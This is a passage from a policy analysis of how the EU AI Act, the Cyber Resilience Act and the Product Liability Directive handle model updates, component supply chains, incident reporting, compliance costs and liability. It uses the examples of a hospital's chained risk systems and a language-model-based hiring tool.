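The *Blue Guide* test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the risk, whereas the AI Act test is only whether the change affects compliance. Read literally, the Act could require a new assessment even for an improvement. An authority would probably not insist on one if the improvement was harmless, but the provider usually has to test the new version to know whether it is. The provider therefore does much of the assessment work before knowing whether the law requires it.

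Under the *Blue Guide*, a company can reuse its old test results in the new assessment for anything the change didn't affect. Software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance.

Schnurr wants the EU's AI Office to publish examples of changes that do and don't cross the threshold, as regulators already do for medical software. His examples would include changes outside the model, such as new tools, different prompts, reconfigured content filters or new arrangements for human oversight. A company that tracks only new model versions would miss these changes.

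### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning the change from the start. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after its release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical file. This exception doesn't mention ordinary updates, but the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23) leaves out any change that the provider foresaw or planned. The vendor of System A, the hospital's surgical risk score, can therefore rely on that definition when it releases a recalibrated version.

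The AI Act says little about how detailed such a plan must be. American device law has gone further. Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal power to approve future changes while it reviews a device. Its guidance on AI devices, from December 2024, calls the maker's proposal a "predetermined change control plan" and expects it to cover:

- the specific changes the maker intends to make
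- how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results a new version must achieve
- the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and combined, and how the maker will control those risks

For System A, the plan might require the vendor to recalibrate the score once a year on recent patients, and allow a release only if the predicted and actual death rates differ by less than one percentage point in every age group. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the vendor can release these updates without a new application. If the vendor wanted the score to cover children too, it would have to apply to the FDA again.

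An FDA reviewer reads the plan before anyone relies on it. In the EU, a notified body would normally do the same for System A, but the maker of a hiring tool approves its own plan under internal control. That maker would have a reason to define the planned changes broadly.

The American plan also has a gap. The maker must consider how an update affects the other functions of its own device, but the ward monitor, System C, is another company's device. System A's vendor could follow an authorised plan exactly and still weaken the hospital's chain of systems.

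### Three changes compared

In one of Schnurr's examples, the vendor of an assessed hiring tool replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Suppose the old version shortlisted 80% of the candidates whom experienced recruiters favoured, regardless of their background. The new version shortlists 88% of most favoured candidates, but only 70% of those who have changed careers. If career-changers are a tenth of the applicants, the overall figure still rises from 80% to 86%.

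The swap has reduced accuracy for a particular group, which affects compliance. Unless the vendor planned for it, the swap is therefore a substantial modification, even if the vendor calls it an upgrade. A line in the technical file saying that the model "may be replaced" should not be enough, because it doesn't specify how the new version will perform. A plan that lists the tests and the minimum result for each group would be much more convincing.

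A supplier further up the chain can also make the swap. If the firm that supplies a chat assistant changes the model behind it, a recruiting tool built on the assistant changes too, even though the recruiting company has done nothing. Article 3(23) does not specify who must make the change. The sensible reading is that the recruiting company remains the provider and must reassess its tool, which it can do only if it knows about the new model.

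#### When the old version disappears

Many integrators avoid unexpected changes to a model by using a fixed version. This works until the model provider switches that version off, and then the integrator must find a replacement or withdraw its product. The AI Act doesn't require providers to keep a version available for any minimum period.

If the provider gives 90 days' notice, the recruiting company could probably choose another model, repeat its tests and sign a new declaration in time, since it assesses its own tool. A medical device maker might need a notified body's approval for the same change, which could easily take longer. An integrator that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers doesn't have this problem, because nobody else can switch the model off.

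Retiring a model could also end the exemption for older products that use it, which lasts only until their design changes significantly. The Act's recitals equate such a change with a substantial modification. A hiring tool sold in 2027 could therefore lose its exemption in 2029 because the model's supplier retired it and the replacement performs differently. The tool's vendor would then have to complete a first full assessment at short notice.

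#### The hospital's risk score

The definition doesn't apply to System A's update, because its vendor planned it, or to Systems B, C and D, because they haven't changed. Yet in the earlier example, the update cut the share of deteriorations the chain catches from 82% to 79%.

The update is arguably substantial after all. If System A's technical file mentions that ward monitors use the score to set their alarms, the vendor's risk assessment should cover what happens when the scores shift. An update with effects beyond that assessment was not properly planned. This argument fails if the vendor doesn't know about the connection.

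The result would be clearer if the law treated the chain as a product. The lower catch rate could then affect the chain's own compliance, and whoever was responsible for the chain would have to reassess it.

The four views assign the work as follows.

| View | Who must notice the change | Who must reassess |
|---|---|---|
| The assembler is the manufacturer | The assembler, for every part | The assembler, for the whole product |
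| The assembler vouches only for the combination | The assembler, if its declaration covers only listed versions | The part's maker checks the part, and the assembler checks again that the parts are compatible |
| The makers share the duty | The maker of the changed part, which must warn the others | The makers of the connected parts, together |
| Whoever connects the parts answers for the result | The hospital or employer | The hospital or employer, for its own patients or applicants |

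In the hospital's case, the third view has the advantage that System A's vendor knows about the update before anyone else. But the vendor can warn System C's maker only if it knows the two systems are connected. The hospital knows this, so it would have to tell both vendors when it connects the systems. Schnurr points out that the AI Act largely does not specify how companies in the supply chain should notify each other of changes.

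Whoever must reassess also needs time to do it. If System A updates itself overnight, the hospital can test the new version only after patients have been exposed to it. A right to postpone updates would solve this, though it shouldn't cover urgent security fixes, since delaying them would leave the hospital open to attack.

Vendors also make a change harder to date when they first give the new version to a random share of their users. Schnurr finds it unclear whether such a trial is still development or already use of a modified system. For high-risk systems, the Act has a separate procedure for tests in real-world conditions, which requires a test plan, oversight by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor therefore shouldn't be able to avoid the rules on modifications by calling a release a test. If it could, two wards in the same hospital could have different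 versions of System A in the same week, and the staff might not know.

### Small changes that add up

A series of minor updates can have the same effect as one major change. Suppose a vendor treats any loss of accuracy below 0.5 percentage points as minor, then releases ten updates that each lower accuracy by 0.4 points. The system has lost 4 points, although no single update required a new assessment.

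Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reassessing whether routine updates have together become a substantial modification. Routine updates could then remain outside the rules. He presents this as a backstop and warns that its benefits must be weighed against the extra work for providers.

Some of that work seems avoidable. A vendor could compare each new version with the assessed version instead of the previous one. In the example, the second update would already exceed the half-point limit. But this wouldn't help with the hospital chain, where the small changes may come from four vendors. There, the periodic check would have to cover the connected systems, and the hospital would be the natural party to arrange it.

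### When one faulty part is in many kits

A company that discovers a fault in a part may not know where all the parts have gone. In November 2023, Nurse Assist recalled sterile water and saline for irrigation, which hospitals use for tasks such as rinsing wounds, because the products might not have been sterile and could have caused serious infections. Nurse Assist had also made them for other brands, including Cardinal Health, McKesson and Medline, and assemblers had packed some of them into medical kits.

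Under the US FDA's recall policy, the supplier notifies its direct customers, who should pass the warning on to their own customers. An assembler has to work out which of its kits contain the affected batches before it can tell hospitals what to look for. If 20 assemblers each used the saline in 150 types of kit, a single fault would require hospitals to check their shelves for 3,000 products.

Tracing is harder when a single code on the kit replaces the codes on its contents, because a hospital that scans the kit may learn nothing about the saline inside. Only the assembler's production records connect the kit to the batch of saline. If those records are poor, the assembler might have to recall every kit that could contain the affected saline.

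This chain of warnings would still be necessary under each of the four views. An assembler that counts as the manufacturer of the whole kit can't recall it until the saline's maker reports the fault, and an assembler that vouches only for the combination has to tell hospitals that a part in the kit is no longer safe.

An AI fault would spread in a similar way, but with some differences. A hospital can sometimes throw away the saline and use the rest of the kit, whereas a recruiting tool is useless without its language model. A developer that provides a model over the internet knows which customers have accounts, but may not know what they have built. If it releases the weights for anyone to download, it may not even know who uses the model.

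The developer of an online model can correct a fault in an afternoon. The correction changes every product built on the model at once, so each integrator has to check whether it has broken something else.

### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers can supply some of this data and must inform the provider where relevant. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

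This is the closest the Act comes to requiring someone to monitor the hospital chain. System C's vendor would have to examine how System A's ratings affect System C's alarms, and an unexpected rise in missed deteriorations should lead the vendor to identify System A's update as the cause. But the vendor needs the hospital's patient outcomes and the dates of System A's updates, and the Act doesn't specify what the hospital has to hand over.

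Article 73 deals with serious incidents. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, these are incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to one of several kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident to the authority of the country where it happened as soon as it finds a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system. It must do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for critical infrastructure and widespread infringements. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem.

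#### Which rules already apply

Whether anyone has to do this yet is debatable. The Future of Life Institute's reprint of the provision, *Article 73*, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, which the July amendments didn't change. Digital Policy Alert accordingly lists the monitoring and reporting duties as already applicable to AI in products such as medical devices.

That reading is hard to apply, because the amendments did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A provider could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027, or August 2028 for a medical device.

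Official guidance doesn't settle the matter. The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 and a reporting template in September 2025. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. These examples would help with the hiring tool, where the rankings get worse for one group but nothing crashes. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to at least May 2026, describes the final guidance as still unpublished.

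The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a reprint of the July amendments, the Commission must now issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. That deadline is three months before the high-risk rules apply to providers of hiring tools and other Annex III systems.

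### Where a report can get stuck

Suppose a patient in the hospital chain dies after System A wrongly rated them low-risk and System C raised no alarm. The hospital would probably contact System C's vendor, because the missing alarm is the most visible failure. The vendor finds that its software applied the loose thresholds correctly. Article 73 does not require System C's vendor to tell System A's vendor about the death.

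The death might not lead to a report under the AI Act. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are reported under device law, which covers malfunctions, deteriorating performance, side effects and inadequate information from the manufacturer. Both vendors could conclude that their products performed as described and report nothing. Under device law, manufacturers must report when they are unsure, but this helps only if a manufacturer suspects its own product.

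The recruiting tool has the same problem with more companies in between. An employer notices that the tool keeps rejecting career-changers and tells the recruiting company, which reports a possible breach of equality law to the national authority. The company suspects the language model, but Article 73 doesn't require it to inform the model's developer, with whom it may have no contract. Other hiring tools built on the same model would keep rejecting the same kinds of applicants.

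Information can also be held up on its way down. If the developer finds the fault, its warning has to pass through the assistant's provider and the recruiting company before it reaches the employer. Even if each company had to pass on the warning within five days, as the makers of the American drug and laser must, the employer might learn of it only after 15 days. In the EU, the companies have such a deadline only if they have agreed on one.

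The article *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the rule that the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to a different body, the AI Office, "without undue delay". The developer must inform national authorities only "as appropriate". Developers of less capable models don't have this duty.

The July amendments simplify reporting when one company, or one group of companies, makes both the model and the high-risk system. Except for some products and sectors, including medical devices, that company now also reports incidents involving the system to the AI Office, which passes the information on to a national authority. The independent recruiting company still reports to its national authority.

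Both sets of reports can still reach the Commission, because national authorities must notify it of serious incidents and the AI Office is part of it. An official could then notice that three unfair hiring tools use the same model, but only if the reports name the model and its version. The template should therefore ask for both.

Schnurr proposes that suppliers and integrators agree on how they will share information. Suppliers would send customers information they wouldn't know to ask for, such as news of an update or an incident in someone else's product. Integrators would request more details when they investigate a problem. He also suggests an industry-wide incident database, modelled on those in aviation and cybersecurity. The database could inform companies that have no contract with each other, such as the vendors of Systems A and C, though someone would still have to recognise that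 the connection caused the incident.

### What security law requires for components

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products, is more specific about faulty parts. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that uses a third-party component must take care that the component doesn't make the product less secure. It must also keep a machine-readable list of at least the product's main software components. Such a list could help the manufacturer trace which products contain a faulty component, as batch records do for the assembler of a surgical kit.

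If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains the component and share any fix it has written. These duties cover open-source components, so a volunteer developer should hear about a vulnerability even from a company that has never contacted them.

Manufacturers must also warn their customers. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and also inform affected users. If the faulty product is a component, those users can include companies that have built it into their own products.

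The Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. In July 2026, the European Commission announced non-binding guidance on this and other topics, with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to Schnurr, the important question in the draft guidance was whether an update created new or greater risks that the original assessment hadn't anticipated. The AI Office could use the same method for AI updates, although it would need different examples.

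Little of this applies directly to the hospital or the recruiting company. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, and a recruiting tool that customers use only through a website may also fall outside it. A model that misreads career-changers' CVs also doesn't have a security vulnerability. But lawmakers could fairly easily adapt the duty to notify a component's maker. The recruiting company would then have to send its evidence to the model's developer, who could check whether other customers' tools had the same fault.

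## What each arrangement costs and where liability falls

Under some of the four views, many companies must repeat the same work. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose 40 integrators use the same language model and each has 25 customers. Assessing a finished product from scratch costs one unit, with 0.6 going to evidence about the model and 0.4 to everything else.

If each integrator counts as a manufacturer and assesses its whole product, the total cost is 40 units. The 40 companies spend 24 of those units investigating the same model.

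If the part makers share the duty, the model provider can produce the evidence about the model once, and the total is 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 16.6 units. This assumes that the same evidence serves every use, which is unlikely. Facts about the training data are the same for everyone, but a test of how well the model ranks shop assistants is of little use to a company that screens loan applicants. If only 0.2 of the 0.6 is reusable, each integrator still has to spend 0.8 units, and the total rises to 0.2 + 40 × 0.8 = 32.2 units.

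Under the second view, the assembler vouches only for the combination, but somebody still has to pay to certify the parts. Suppose each of the 40 integrators spends 0.1 units on checking that its parts are compatible and signing a declaration. The declarations cost 4 units in total. Certifying the model costs another 0.6 units, and certifying the other parts costs perhaps 0.3 per product. The total is 0.6 + 40 × (0.3 + 0.1), or 16.6 units again. It would fall to 4.9 if all the integrators bought identical parts and could share one set of certificates. It would rise to 32.6 if the parts affected each other so much that each integrator had to spend 0.5 units on testing them together.

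Under the fourth view, 1,000 customers who each assess the system from scratch spend 1,000 units in total. They could instead rely on the integrator's assessment and test only what is specific to their own workplace. Even at 0.05 units per customer, these tests would add 50 units, which is more than the integrators spend in total under the first view.

Updates widen these gaps. If the model provider replaces the model twice in a year and each replacement needs new evidence, the cost rises by 48 units under the first view and by 1.2 units with full reuse.

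### From units to euros

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) made the best-known estimates of compliance costs in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Commission. They estimated that meeting the planned requirements would cost about €29,000 for a reference system that costs €170,000 to develop. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* takes its headline figure from this estimate, which assumes that the company does none of the required work already.

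The Commission's impact assessment used much lower figures, €6,000 to €7,000 per system plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, which analyses both documents, identifies the study as the Commission's main source. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from different assumptions, such as how much of the work a careful developer would do anyway.

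Both documents date from 2021, before most integrators were building on large language models. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a more recent range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system and attributes it to the Commission. The range covers only systems already subject to product safety and quality management rules, and Mills expects higher costs for others. The article appeared on a trade news site, so the range deserves some caution.

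The totals below are based on a price of €30,000 per unit. The conversion is rough because the study's figure covers the work of meeting the requirements as well as proving that they are met.

| Arrangement | Units | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each integrator assesses its whole product | 40 | €1.2 million |
| Integrators sign declarations, and each product needs its own part certificates | 16.6 | €498,000 |
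| Makers share the duty, and all the model evidence is reusable | 16.6 | €498,000 |
| Makers share the duty, and a third of the model evidence is reusable | 32.2 | €966,000 |
| Each customer starts afresh | 1,000 | €30 million |

These totals leave out the largest expense, a quality management system. A provider of a high-risk system must have these documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year in upkeep. If none of the 40 integrators had one, together they would spend €7.7 million to €13.2 million before upkeep. Full reuse of the model evidence saves only €702,000 compared with the first view, so the number of companies that count as providers affects the total cost much more than how well they share evidence.

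The main dispute about the estimates was whether to count this expense. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included it in his own estimate. Commission staff called that "misleading", because most companies making AI systems already had such a system. Axel Voss (2022), a German centre-right member of the European Parliament (MEP), calculated that the cost would cut an average smaller company's profits by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a 10% profit margin.

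The Commission's assumption is reasonable for medical device makers, which need a quality management system under device law anyway, but much less convincing for a twelve-person company that sells hiring software. However, Voss's 40% corresponds to about €400,000, which is roughly the top of the study's range plus a year's upkeep. In later years, upkeep would take about 7% of the same company's profits. The Act also lets providers adapt the system to their size, so a very small company should pay less than the study's range.

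### What the queue for device certificates showed

Makers can't always get an assessment on time, even if they can pay for it. When the MDR replaced the older device rules, makers originally had until May 2024 to obtain new certificates for many devices already on sale. According to the Commission's later proposal to postpone the deadline, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. Almost 23,000 certificates under the older rules were due to expire by the deadline. Parliament and Council responded in March 2023 by extending the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

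The notified bodies were not solely to blame, since many makers applied late or sent incomplete files. But the shortage led lawmakers to leave devices on sale under the older rules for longer, which delayed the protection that a more demanding assessment was meant to provide. This matters for AI too. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, lists the limited capacity of notified bodies among the obstacles to applying the AI Act.

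The CV-ranking tool avoids this problem because its maker assesses it, but the hospital's chain of AI systems might not. If 300 hospitals each connected their AI devices differently, and the law required a notified body to examine every combination, there would be 300 new files, equal to about 15% of all the MDR certificates issued by October 2022. Notified bodies would also have to re-examine some of these whenever a vendor updated its system. Examining a few common combinations and letting hospitals copy them would be far more practical.

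### Who has to compensate an injured person

Lawmakers arguably needn't decide who assesses the whole product as long as the right companies have to pay for any harm, because those companies would then do whatever testing is worth its cost. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), partly takes this approach.

Under the directive, manufacturers must compensate people for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive covers software however it reaches the user, and its recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The recitals don't mention providers of general-purpose models, but a model is presumably software too.

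The rules cover products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording in May, which would have started them a day later. Products put on the market before then remain under the 1985 directive. The liability rules will therefore apply to new AI products about a year before the AI Act's requirements for hiring tools, and 20 months before those for medical devices.

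Several companies can be liable for the same harm.

| Company | When it is liable | Defence available only to it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the finished product | The product is defective, even if the cause is a part that the maker built in or agreed to | None |
| Maker of a part | The part is defective and made the product defective, and the product's maker built it in or agreed to it | The defect comes from the product's design or the product maker's instructions |
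| Company that substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control, then supplies it or puts it into service | The modified product is defective | The defect is in a portion of the product that the change didn't affect |

The directive uses the test for a substantial modification in product safety law, where that law has one. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a high-risk AI system can therefore also be liable as its manufacturer.

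When two companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Suppose a court awards a family €500,000 and the product's maker pays. If national law assigns 70% of the blame to the supplier of a part, the maker can try to recover €350,000 from the supplier. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the maker loses that money and the family keeps the full award.

So the directive combines the first and third views. The assembler is liable for the whole product, and the makers of defective parts are liable alongside the assembler.

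#### The rule for small software makers

The directive expressly allows a company that builds someone else's software into its product to give up its right to recover money from the software's maker, if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. Under EU rules, that means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large group can't use a small subsidiary to qualify.

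For example, System C's vendor might buy a program from a 20-person firm to filter out faulty sensor readings, and agree to such a waiver. If the program deletes a genuine warning and a patient dies, the vendor can't make the firm reimburse it for any damages. But the patient's family can still sue the firm directly, because the waiver doesn't apply to them.

This rule does not help a small integrator that builds on a large company's model, because the integrator is liable for the finished product and the rule protects suppliers smaller than the integrator. Under the directive, national law determines whether a large model provider can obtain the same waiver through its standard terms.

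#### What a court could ask about the hospital chain

Suppose again that a patient dies after System A wrongly rated them low-risk and System C raised no alarm. The vendors could still be liable even if they showed that their products worked as described, because a product's safety depends partly on the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. A court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The directive gives the example of a smoke alarm, which is very similar to a ward monitor.

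However, System C's vendor isn't automatically liable for System A's mistake. It would be if System A were a component whose connection the vendor had authorised or consented to. Under the recitals, merely making the connection technically possible or recommending certain brands doesn't count as consent. The family might therefore have to show that System C was itself unsafe, for instance because it relaxed its alarms based on a single score.

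The hospital could also be liable if it wrote software to convert one system's output for the other. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and the recitals extend the rules to products made for publicly funded services. If the hospital only connected the systems as their instructions allowed, it probably made no product, and the family would need to rely on national law, such as negligence rules.

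A certificate is not a defence in itself, but failing to comply can weaken the maker's defence. If the family shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The recitals apply this to a product that lacks legally required logging. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the family can show that what it must presume is likely but the case is too complex for them to prove.

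The directive lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including trade secrets under protective measures, but it doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties. If the family sues only System C's vendor, that vendor can't use the directive to obtain System A's test records. An integrator facing a claim over a model has the same problem and may have to rely on whatever access its supply contract gives.

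#### Why the rejected applicant gets nothing

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used solely for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. If the recruiting tool unfairly rejects a career-changer, the directive doesn't cover the lost salary, so that person would have to sue under equality law or other national rules, probably starting with the employer.

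The same gap exists for financial agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive doesn't prevent this, because it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

### Which countries are ready

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and several will probably be late. Fewer than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

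Germany has since passed a new act that covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), but courts will still have to work out when a software fault leads to compensation. In Austria, the public consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A person generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until it becomes part of national law. A patient in a country that is late to adopt the directive may therefore have to rely for a while on the older rules, under which it was disputed whether software was a product.

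National laws will still differ in some ways after every country has implemented the directive. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. The makers of two AI systems that unexpectedly fail on the same patients might try this defence, but according to Reed Smith, Finland continues to exclude it. Finland and Sweden also propose less demanding wording for the presumption in complex cases, and it is unclear whether the directive allows that.

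### What contracts can and cannot move

Reed Smith advises companies to review the indemnity and recourse terms in their contracts. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another company for specified losses. For example, a recruiting company could ask its model provider to cover the cost of withdrawing the tool if the model is faulty. This seems proper, since the company with more control over a risk can often bear it more cheaply.

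But such a contract only moves money between the companies that signed it. It can't limit what an injured person may claim under the directive, and it generally can't release a company from its duties to a regulator. The one possible exception is the AI Act's rule on rebranding, whose wording on contracts is unclear. The neighbouring rules on substantial modification and changes of purpose don't mention contracts, so even on the most generous reading, a company that turns a chat assistant into a hiring tool can't use a contract to avoid the provider's role.

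An indemnity also covers losses only up to its limits, and only if the company that gave it can pay. Suppose an authority fines the recruiting company €200,000, and its supplier has agreed to cover losses up to the past year's fees of €30,000. The recruiting company must pay the other €170,000 itself and still correct the tool. In some countries, courts may refuse to enforce a promise to reimburse a fine.

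### The AI Liability Directive and calls to revive it

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people whom product liability leaves out. It covered claims under national law in which the victim has to prove fault. Victims could have more easily obtained evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, linked a company's fault to what its AI system did. The rejected career-changer might have benefited, because the proposal was not limited to physical harm.

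The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" during a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026. He also argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover parts of the problem. MEP Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had objected in an interview that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

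The parties that usually support the Commission are divided over AI liability. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green MEPs want a new liability law, and that the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development too. The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook.

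The split doesn't quite follow party lines. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute names Voss among the MEPs who see gaps in the law after recent incidents with AI agents. Voss had criticised the cost of the AI Act in 2022. The two positions are compatible because, at least until something goes wrong, liability rules cost a careful company less than a compulsory quality system does.

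There is a similar debate in the United States. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act to help third parties sue the companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Even a generous liability law would not replace assessment before sale, because many victims never find out what harmed them. Suppose testing Systems A and C together costs €30,000 and would prevent one death, for which a court would award €200,000. If only one family in ten would ever trace such a death to the connection between the systems, the vendors would expect to pay €20,000 in damages, so skipping the test would save them money. Easier access to evidence would help families who already suspect the software, but most rejected job applicants will never have a reason to request that evidence.
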